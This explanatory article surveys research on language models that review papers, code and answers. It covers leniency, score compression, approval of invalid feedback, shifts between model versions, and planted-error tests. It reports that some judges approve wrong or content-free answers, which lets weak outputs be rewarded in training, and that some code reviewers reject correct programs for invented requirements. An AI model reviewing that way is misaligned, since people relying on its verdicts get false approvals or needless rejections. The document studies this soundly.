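# Leniency and deference in language models that review others' work

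## How a language model reviews work and how its reviews are tested

A language model, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to requests. Companies, laboratories and conferences also use language models to assess work, including marking answers, looking for bugs in code and reviewing research papers. A language model in this role is called a reviewing model, and one that returns only a score or a choice between answers is called a judge. The work under review may come from a person, another model or the reviewing model itself.

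Language models already review work on a large scale. GitHub's Copilot model carries out more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026). AAAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence, gave a model-written review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 edition (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

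A language model that approves someone's work may have checked it or just gone along with it. Diligence means checking the work closely enough that the verdict follows from its merits. Capture means that a checker systematically favors the interests of the party under review because of their relationship.

A single approval doesn't show whether a reviewer is sound or captured. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had given the clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear accepts 6.8. Working from the text alone, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. A 7 would have seemed fair to someone who had submitted a strong paper, and they could not have known from it that a weak paper got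 the same score. The scores don't prove capture, however, since a reviewer that cannot tell good papers from bad ones would also produce them.

### Scoring, choosing and writing a review

The simplest format is a score for a single item. Whoever runs the judge combines the task, the work and an instruction into one prompt. *CodeJudgeBench*, a set of programming tasks for testing judges, writes this as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the programming problem, r the response under review, q the instruction and J the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical instruction, which tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, rate the work for its helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and reason step by step before giving a whole number from 1 to 10. Some users add a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the facts, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria.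 Without these, the judge has nothing to compare the item with, so the score depends on the model's own standard for what a 7 means.

Choosing between two items avoids the scale altogether. The prompt holds the task and two candidates, A and B, and the judge names the better one. A heap of such choices is not yet a ranking, so researchers borrow a rating system from chess. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, used the Elo system to rank research papers. If papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

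E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and after the comparison A's rating becomes R_A + 32 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two papers with equal ratings E_A is ½, so the winner gains 16 points. A paper rated 400 points above its rival gains only about 3 by winning and drops about 29 by losing. Each paper went through ten comparisons on average, and Huang and Zhou then stretched the final ratings onto a scale from 1 to 10. *APRES* (2026) applies a related system, Glicko-2, to a judge that reads two papers along with their reviews and picks the better paper.

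Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models write full reviews using the official ICLR 2027 review form. The model reads the paper's main text, lists strengths and weaknesses, and writes questions for the authors. It then gives three sub-scores, a confidence level and a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counts a 3 or a 4 as on the accept side and calls the fraction of reviews with those ratings the accept share.

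AAAI's system reviewed each paper in stages. It converted the paper to plain text, then looked for errors in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, in that order. The model could run Python code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and search the web to see how the work related to earlier research. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. The final review gave no score or recommendation because the organisers left the verdict to people, and the model did not replace any human reviewer.

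Language models that review code often don't give a verdict either. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a system in which several agents (copies of the model that each work through a task on their own) search a proposed change for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the change. But a busy programmer may well take a review that reports no bugs as approval, and GitHub states that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews.

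The format of a verdict usually depends on its purpose. To rank chatbots, developers tend to compare answers in pairs, which the 2023 paper on the MT-Bench question set made common. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback as another use of pairs. Single scores suit tasks that need an absolute measure of quality. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which concerns judges that mark students' mathematics, gives grading, educational feedback and reward modelling as examples.

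In reward modelling, a judge scores the answers a model writes during training, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A judge that gives bad answers high scores therefore trains the model to produce more of them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges on medical and scientific questions, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the final scores. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rubrics with gaps, overlaps or criteria that favour worse answers make the judge less accurate and the training rewards worse.

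### Tests with known answers

Some work has a right answer, or at least a verdict that experts can establish. A mathematics problem has a solution, and a researcher who plants an error in a paper knows where it is. Researchers can then measure the share of good work that a reviewer approves (the true positive rate) and the share of bad work that it rejects (the true negative rate). A reviewer needs both rates to be high, because one that approves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

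Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be badly misleading when few of the items under review are invalid. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts sorted the feedback from six of the models into valid and invalid items, and fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same feedback. Most approved more than 96% of the valid items but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid, a judge at exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, less often than a judge that approved everything, which would be right about 92.5% of the time.

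Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, keeps a judge from scoring well by approving nearly everything. The judge that approves 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones scores 60.5%, and the one that approves everything scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid items, the highest rate of the fourteen judges, and approved 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest. Its plain accuracy would be about eleven points below that of the judge that approves everything, but its balanced accuracy is higher, at about 69%.

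Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer this measure when the judge's job is to compare models. Suppose that a fraction x of a model's answers is good. The judge will approve a fraction

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x),

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the share of bad answers that it approves. If two models differ in true quality by Δx, the judge will show a difference of only (TPR − FPR) · Δx. For the judge at 96% and 25%, the factor is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as about two. Leniency toward bad work thus hides progress as well as faults. The problem mostly disappears when the judge compares answers in pairs, because the right answer is A about as often as B and plain accuracy serves well enough.

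Companies that sell code review can also study how developers respond to it. GitHub tests Copilot against known code issues, counts developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and tracks whether programmers fix the flagged issues before they merge the change. The developers' responses show whether a comment was useful, but not how many bugs Copilot missed.

### Tests against human opinion

A research paper has no answer key, so researchers compare a model's review of it with other reviewers' opinions. They do this in two ways.

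One is the average level. If human reviewers give a set of papers a mean of 5 and the model gives 7, the model is lenient by two points. Leniency always needs a reference of this kind, either human ratings or known answers, because a high score may be deserved. The other is rank correlation, which leaves the level aside and measures whether the model and the humans put the papers in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's ρ. Each side's scores become ranks, and if no papers tie,

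ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of papers and d the gap between a paper's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1. Adding two points to every score changes the average level and leaves ρ exactly where it was.

Rank correlation is one measure of discrimination, or how well a reviewer's scores separate better work from worse. Another is the gap between a model's scores for accepted and rejected papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) measured that gap on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave accepted papers a median of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 8 and 6. The gap was two points for all three models, but Gemini's median for rejected papers equaled the other models' median for accepted ones. None of the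 three used either end of the scale from 0 to 10, whereas the human reviewers used both. This is called compression, the use of only a small part of the scale. In extreme cases, it leaves so many papers tied that the scores barely rank them.

Reviewers can put papers in the same order and still differ widely in level. Suppose a conference receives 100 submissions, of which 30 deserve acceptance. Two reviewers, Lenient and Harsh, rank the papers identically, with all 30 deserving papers at the top. Lenient accepts the top 80, and Harsh accepts the top 12.

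| Invented reviewer | Accept share | Good papers approved | Bad papers rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 30 of 30 | 20 of 70 | 50% | 64% |
| Harsh | 12% | 12 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 82% | 70% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 70% | 50% |

Lenient and Harsh have a rank correlation of 1, but an author's chances of acceptance differ greatly between them. Either would make no mistakes if it accepted only its top 30 papers. Now suppose that 90 of the 100 papers deserve acceptance. A reviewer who approves everything is 90% accurate, while a conscientious reviewer who approves 80 of the 90 good papers and rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones is only 88% accurate.

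Real models come close to this. On one sample of 24 ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found an accept share of 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September. The accept share in human reviews of the same papers was 31%. On 57 further papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, but their accept shares differed by 44 percentage points. Guo advises researchers to report the ranking and the scale separately.

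The review format can produce a similar gap within a single model. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, once by scoring each paper directly and once by comparing papers in pairs, with 6 out of 10 as the line for acceptance. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with correlations of 0.422 and 0.410 against the human scores. But direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that humans had placed below the line, while the paired method rejected 66.4%. Huang and Zhou then took all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's line until it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers did. With these lines, direct scoring agreed with the human verdicts slightly better than the paired method. The paired method's earlier advantage came from where its scores fell on the scale, partly because stretching its ratings from 1 to 10 forces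 some papers to the bottom. With the line at 6, both methods were less accurate on the full set than rejecting every paper would have been.

### How well human reviewers agree

Human reviewers do not agree closely with one another, so a correlation of 0.4 with human opinion is less poor than it sounds. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured agreement between reviewers by sending the same papers to two independent committees.

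Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference and ran the original experiment, which they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They drew about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, and both committees reviewed 166 papers. The committees agreed to accept 22 and reject 101, but disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

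The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The two committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58, compared with 0.55 in 2014.

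These results can be expressed in the measures used for judges. With one 2021 committee's decisions as the answer key, the other committee approved about 49% of the "good" papers and rejected about 85% of the "bad" ones, a balanced accuracy of roughly 67%. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares its Automated Reviewer with a human figure of 66%. The reviewer reached 69% on papers from before its underlying model's knowledge cutoff and 66% on later ones. A model at that level matches a human committee, but this is a lower bar than it may seem because committees often disagree about which papers to accept.

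Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual reviewers. They split each score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's habitual leniency or severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper, which no other reviewer shared. The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. NeurIPS chairs have routinely subtracted habitual leniency or severity from scores since at least 2005. After that correction, half of the remaining variance came from the reviewer's own opinion.

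Averaging several reviewers' ratings cancels out some of their individual opinions, so a fair test compares one model with one human. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found that a single reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the mean of the other two. On 99 of the papers, the correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a single human, although the margin is uncertain with so few papers.

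Agreement between reviewers does not prove that their judgments are right. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate this with two committees that would agree perfectly and still be wrong, because both accept papers according to how many references they contain. The same caution applies to a model that agrees with people. In Huang and Zhou's test, GPT-4o-mini reached its correlation of 0.42 from titles and abstracts alone, without seeing any proofs or tables of results.

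## Leniency in scores and approvals, and how it changes between model versions

People who call a reviewing model lenient may mean that it scores everything too high, that its scores all fall in a narrow range, or that it approves wrong answers. These faults can occur separately, and they need different remedies. If a reviewer scores every paper two points too high, a conference can compensate by raising its acceptance threshold. But if a reviewer gives every paper an 8, no threshold can separate the good papers from the bad ones. A reviewer that approves wrong answers may have too low a threshold for approval, or it may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

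### High averages and narrow ranges

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (August 2026), Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. They used the first submitted version of each paper, since later versions may already fix the problems reviewers raised. The results show two of the faults.

| Reviewer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gap between accepted and rejected papers | Rank correlation with human mean |
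|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.53 | n/a |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 0.8 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GPT-5 scored papers two and a half points higher than the human reviewers did on average, but it ranked them in roughly the same order, and its gap between accepted and rejected papers was more than half as large as theirs. Llama and Qwen gave even higher scores, which were almost unrelated to whether a paper was accepted. Subtracting 3.6 points from each of those scores would match the human average but wouldn't help an editor choose between papers.

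Another comparison from the same month found that leniency depends on the provider. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted their 300 ICLR 2026 papers into rejections, posters (ordinary acceptances) and orals (the few papers chosen for a talk). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all three groups higher than the human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from the humans on rejections and posters, but they scored orals lower. None of the models' scores separated orals from posters, although the human medians were 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for posters. An outstanding paper would therefore lose its advantage over an ordinary acceptance, even where the model's average score looked fair.

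GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model from 2024, compressed its scores severely. When Huang and Zhou had it score 232 submissions directly, 97% of its scores fell between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for the highest score. It gave a 7 to a rejected paper on mapping the history of a research field, which all three human reviewers had given a 1 out of 10. Huang and Zhou then showed the model three similar papers whose human scores averaged 3.7, and it gave the paper a 7 again.

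Huang and Zhou found in October 2026 that averaging several ratings of each paper improved the ranking but did not fix the failure to reject. With five ratings per paper instead of one, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.396 to 0.482. But with the acceptance threshold at 6, agreement on accept-or-reject decisions stayed at a Cohen's κ of 0.046, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

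The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a model's score is

s = q + b + e,

where q is the score the paper deserves, b a constant excess and e random noise. Averaging k independent ratings divides the variance of e by k, but b stays the same size. A weak paper that draws a 7, a 7 and an 8 still has a mean above 6. Moving the line to match the human rejection rate worked far better: κ reached 0.288 with a single rating per paper.

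### Approval of wrong answers

Jain and colleagues call the third fault agreeableness bias. Most of their fourteen judges approved over 96% of valid feedback on students' programs but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Their October 2025 paper also shows that a panel of judges is a weak defence, because the judges tended to miss the same invalid items. A majority vote of all fourteen rejected only 19.2% of the invalid items, and more than a quarter got past every judge.

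Jain and colleagues did better by having the panel reject an item if at least four of its fourteen judges called it invalid. This raised the rejection rate for invalid items to 30.9%, while the panel still approved 95.5% of valid ones. They also used items that people had already marked to estimate each judge's error rates, then corrected its verdicts accordingly. Using five sets of marked feedback, they estimated the share of valid items in a sixth set to within 1.2 percentage points. The correction gives a fair estimate of the overall quality of a model's feedback, but it cannot identify which items are invalid.

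*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the judges that developers use in training, also finds that most lean towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges even approve text with no mathematical content. Given only single symbols or stock opening phrases, Llama-3-70B wrongly approved an average of 80.6% and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. The survey also reports that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones, which is consistent with the poor performance of majority votes.

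Smaller models also tend to be lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. That figure may overstate their leniency, because a judge that sees mostly wrong answers has more chances to make this kind of error.

Other judges are too strict. In one test that *Checking the Checkers* covers, AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Models that review code can also reject it for made-up reasons. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) categorizes the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. Some models rejected programs for failing to meet a speed requirement that the task didn't include. Others rejected them for harmless rounding or an off-by-one error that didn't exist.

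### Twenty models on the same submissions

In the widest test of leniency across versions, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions between 8 and 15 November 2026. The conference had not yet made its decisions, so they could not have been in any model's training data, and Guo turned off web access. The main sample had 24 papers, eight each with low, middling and high human ratings. Every model received the same review form and the same instruction to rate like a typical reviewer, without inflating or deflating scores.

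The table gives the accept share (ratings of 3 or 4 out of 4) for fourteen of the models and shows how well each model's ranking matched the mean human rating. Guo got the rankings by asking each model to place each paper on a percentile scale from 0 (weakest submission) to 100 (strongest).

| Model | Released (2026) | Accept share | Rank correlation with human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 0.44 |
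| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 0.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 13% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 17% | 0.31 |
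| GPT-6 Astra | September | 4% | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 29% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 4% | 0.24 |
| Human reviews | n/a | 31% | n/a |

The other six models accepted between 0% and 8%. In under eight months, Claude Opus went from far more generous than the human reviewers to far harsher, though its ranking stayed about as good as before. Gemini's acceptance rate fell just as steeply between 3.8 Flash and 4 Hydrogen.

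Because twenty-four papers is a small sample, Guo repeated the comparison on larger sets, including a random sample with a preregistered test. Opus 4.6 put 62% of 183 random submissions on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 put 10% there. On 60 of those submissions, the share was 68% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 15% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper in either comparison moved from reject to accept. Chance cannot explain drops this large, since running the same model twice on the main sample moved at most five papers between accept and reject.

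Scores stayed compressed even as the averages improved. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, while the human reviewers gave a 1 or a 4 in 12 of 72. The usual grade did change, falling from a 3 under Opus 4.6 (18 of its 22 reviews) to a 2 under Opus 5.5 (21 of 24).

Strict scoring can put even excellent papers on the reject side, as Guo found in a test on 24 papers that had won awards at leading conferences in 2025 and 2026. Guo excluded, for each model, any paper that the model recognised. GPT-6 Astra rated 18 of the remaining 20 on the reject side, GPT-6.1 Sol 16 of 20, Claude Opus 5.5 7 of 12, Fable 5.2 5 of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon 6 of 16. The GPT models also did not place the award winners well above ordinary submissions, which a strict reviewer could still have done. GPT-6.1 Sol put the award winners at a median percentile of 56.5, the same as the main sample,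 while Gemini 4 Argon put them at 77 and the main sample at 58.

### Whether the critique or the rating became harsher

A later version could be harsher because it finds more faults in a paper, or because it gives a lower rating for the same faults. To separate these causes, Guo took reviews that two versions had written of the same paper and removed every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection. Each version then rated both stripped critiques in a fresh session, without seeing the paper. The accept shares for Opus 4.6 and 5.5, on the 22 papers both had reviewed, were as follows.

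| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 36% | 64% |
| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In their original reviews, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of these papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. Guo splits this 68-point fall into three terms.

- The critique term is the effect of replacing the earlier critique with the later one, averaged over the two raters: ½[(0 − 36) + (7 − 64)], or about −47 points.
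- The scorer term is the effect of replacing the earlier rater with the later one, averaged over the two critiques: ½[(64 − 36) + (7 − 0)], or about +17 points.
- The verdict term compares how far each version's original rating exceeded its rating of its own stripped critique: (14 − 7) − (82 − 36), or −39 points.

The three terms add up to the whole fall, apart from rounding. The scorer term is positive because Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 when judging the same critique. Opus 5.5 was harsher overall partly because it wrote harsher critiques. The rest of the difference came from Opus 4.6's habit of accepting papers despite its own criticisms, which Opus 5.5 had mostly lost. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers, but only 36% when it read its own criticisms in a fresh context.

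The effect of the critiques held up in further tests. GPT-6.1 Sol, an outside model, rated both sets of Opus critiques on 79 papers, and the accept share was 35 percentage points lower with the later critiques than with the earlier ones. Guo then had another model rewrite every critique in neutral language, keeping each technical point but dropping words such as "serious" or "impressive". The later critiques still lowered the accept share by 24 points, so most of the difference came from their content.

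Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper in the rewritten critiques, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Its judgments suggest that most of the extra weaknesses were real, but the check did not measure their importance.

When the rater could see the paper as well as the critique, the critique term for Opus was still −36 points, but the scorer term went from +17 to −14, which made Opus 5.5 the harsher rater. Guo tested the Gemini line only without the paper, and there the critique term accounted for 51 of the 71 points. Between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the critique term was −4 points without the paper and −21 with it. The fall in the GPT line was only 25 points, so its cause is less certain.

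### Ranking, recognised papers and stated limitations

Both harsh and lenient model versions can rank papers about as well as a person can. In Guo's test from the previous section, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each agreed with two of a paper's human reviewers more closely than the third reviewer did. On 119 papers, the correlation was 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra, against 0.14 for the human. The advantage was between 0.17 and 0.21 for all three models, though each 95% interval just includes zero. On the main sample, 16 of the 20 models did better than the single human reviewer.

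These results come from the percentiles. The ratings lose much of the information that the percentiles capture. Guo checked this on 40 ICLR 2026 papers whose outcomes were public, using the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.49 with its ratings and 0.66 with its percentiles, and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.51 and 0.72. Both models could tell accepted and rejected papers apart somewhat, but their ratings didn't show it because they gave nearly every paper a 2.

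Tests on papers with public outcomes may be unreliable because a model may remember the papers. Given only the titles of 60 such papers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named the first author of 27, all correctly. Fable 5.2 recognised 24. Neither model claimed to recognise any of 20 invented titles. The two GPT models recognised none of the real titles.

Opus 4.6 was more lenient toward papers it said it knew, but Opus 5.5 was not. In 11 reviews of decided papers, Opus 4.6 said it knew the paper, and it accepted all 11, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that the authors had withdrawn. Guo expected about five acceptances based on how the model treated similar papers. Opus 5.5 said it knew 14 papers and accepted five, as expected.

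Opus 4.6's claims to recognise papers may not reflect real memory, however. It also said it recognised 19 of the ICLR 2027 submissions, all of which first appeared online months after its release, and it accepted 15 of them. Perhaps it tends to call a paper familiar when it rates the paper highly.

Guo also tested whether papers score lower for admitting weaknesses. He took 21 public papers and deleted the passages that stated limitations or negative results. For comparison, he deleted background text of similar length from the same papers. Percentiles fell by 1.1 points for the GPT models and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 when the limitations and negative results were removed, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Opus 5.5 accepted the same four papers either way. Claude models from Opus 5 onward praised honest reporting of limitations in half to two-thirds of their reviews.

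### What asking for strictness changes

A conference that finds its reviewing model too lenient can tell it to be stricter. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. Four of the prompts compare as follows.

| Prompt | Mean excess over human scores | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
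| Paper and review form only | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Critical tone | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Strict guidance of the kind given to area chairs | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Past score patterns and an order to mark down | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

The prompt based on guidance for area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend decisions) told DeepSeek to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided. It removed most of the excess in the average score but hardly changed how the model ranked the papers. A typical score was still almost a point from the human mean, but the average came closer because papers the model now rated too low offset those it still rated too high. The last prompt brought the average closest to the human one, although it produced the worst ranking. It told the model to settle on a rating and then usually subtract about a point, so we can infer little about the model's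 judgement from the close match.

Strict prompts do not make different models equally lenient either. When Guo removed the sentence about not inflating scores from his own prompt, the share of papers accepted rose by 8 to 21 points, but Opus 4.6 and 5.5 stayed 74 points apart. He then told both versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that only the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6 accepted 92%. The instruction may have failed because each model reviewed one paper at a time and had to estimate whether it was in the top 30%. Opus 4.6 already gave a 3 to any paper it placed above about the 42nd percentile, and later Opus versions set that threshold between the 52nd and 58th percentiles.

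### Whether models are lenient by nature

Fifteen of the twenty models Guo tested accepted a smaller share of the main sample than the human reviewers did. This rules out the general claim that language models are lenient by nature, which the evidence up to 2025 had made easy to believe. Guo's results also weaken the case for reading leniency as capture. The accept share fell by about 70 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, although the authors, the papers and the model's role stayed the same. If a relationship with the authors had made Opus 4.6 generous, Opus 5.5 should have been generous too.

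Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a new model version is sometimes more lenient than the one before it, although Guo's results might suggest that each version is harsher. They had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals and registered their analysis beforehand. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but not clearly so on a larger pool. In a less controlled comparison, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

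Zhang and Yang describe a judge as a function that turns a proposal x into a score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w is the weight of each criterion, b is an offset applied to every proposal, and g converts the total into a mark on the scale. A change in b raises or lowers all scores, making the judge more lenient or harsher, but keeps the proposals in the same order. A change in w alters the order of some proposals. If g becomes nearly flat, the scores bunch together, which is called compression.

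The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 is an example of the last case. The newer version had a higher average score, but 93% of its scores for 300 proposals were identical. It still wrote a different rationale for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. The problem was in how it turned criticism into scores, and it was specific to this task, since the same version's scores varied normally when it reviewed code.

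A change in a model's average score can reflect better judgment. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, and it was far better at separating sound test proposals from flawed ones. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mainly because Qwen 3.5 had scored sound proposals too low. The averages alone show only that Gemma became harsher and Qwen more lenient, but both also became better at telling good work from bad.

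The same model can also look lenient in one study and fair in another. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored ICLR 2026 rejections and posters close to how human reviewers did, but it accepted 82% of Guo's ICLR 2027 sample. Part of the explanation is that the model rated the newer papers higher. When Guo gave it ICLR 2026 papers, it accepted 28%, excluding those it claimed to recognise. All five models he tried on both sets placed the newer papers 9 to 20 percentile points higher. Opus 4.6 has a low acceptance threshold, so a shift of that size moves many papers above it. Guo's two samples also differed in make-up, so the figures are not a clean comparison of the two years.

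Anyone who replaces a reviewing model therefore needs to test the new version on their own material. Zhang and Yang propose collecting about 200 trial scores on proposals of known quality. If the scores have bunched together, the new model should not be used. If the proposals rank in a different order, old work needs to be scored again. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, correcting them is enough.

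Guo tried a simpler fix, in which each version accepts the 30% of papers it rated highest. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their raw ratings. But neither version's decisions came measurably closer to those of the human reviewers.

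## Whether reviewing models find the faults

A reviewer scrutinises a paper when it finds the real faults and raises few false ones. Researchers measure these two abilities separately. Recall is the share of a paper's real faults that a review names, and precision is the share of the review's criticisms that are real faults. Suppose that a paper has five faults. One reviewer makes four criticisms and gets three right, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%. Another makes twenty criticisms and gets four right, so its recall is 80% but its precision only 20%. The second reviewer found one more fault, but the author has to work through sixteen false alarms to benefit from it. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number,

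F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. The first reviewer scores 0.67 and the second 0.32.

A harsh reviewer may do badly on both measures. It could read only the abstract of each paper, rate every one 2 out of 4, and always complain about missing baselines and unclear writing. A few of the complaints would be right, since many papers lack a baseline, and the low acceptance rate would look like rigour. The models that rejected correct programs for breaking a speed limit that wasn't in the task were harsh in this way. Guo's check of Claude Opus 5.5 was more reassuring, since the papers supported most of the weaknesses it listed, but the check measured only precision and didn't cover the faults Opus 5.5 missed.

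To measure recall, researchers need a complete list of a paper's faults, and nobody has one for an ordinary submission. Some researchers therefore insert known faults into papers.

### Planting errors in papers

Alharbi used this method in August 2026 on 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026. In one example, a paper claims a 2.25× speed-up near the beginning and reports the same figure in its results. Alharbi changes the first figure to 2.5× and leaves the second alone, so the paper contradicts itself. The second figure has to stay because without it no reader could know that 2.5× was wrong, and a reviewer could not be faulted for missing the error.

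An answer key records where each error is and what is wrong. The reviewing model, which is not told about the changes, then reads the altered paper and writes an ordinary review. Finally, a judge compares the review with the key. In Alharbi's test, the judge counted an error as found only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong, with a supporting quotation. Alharbi re-examined 63 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 92% of them.

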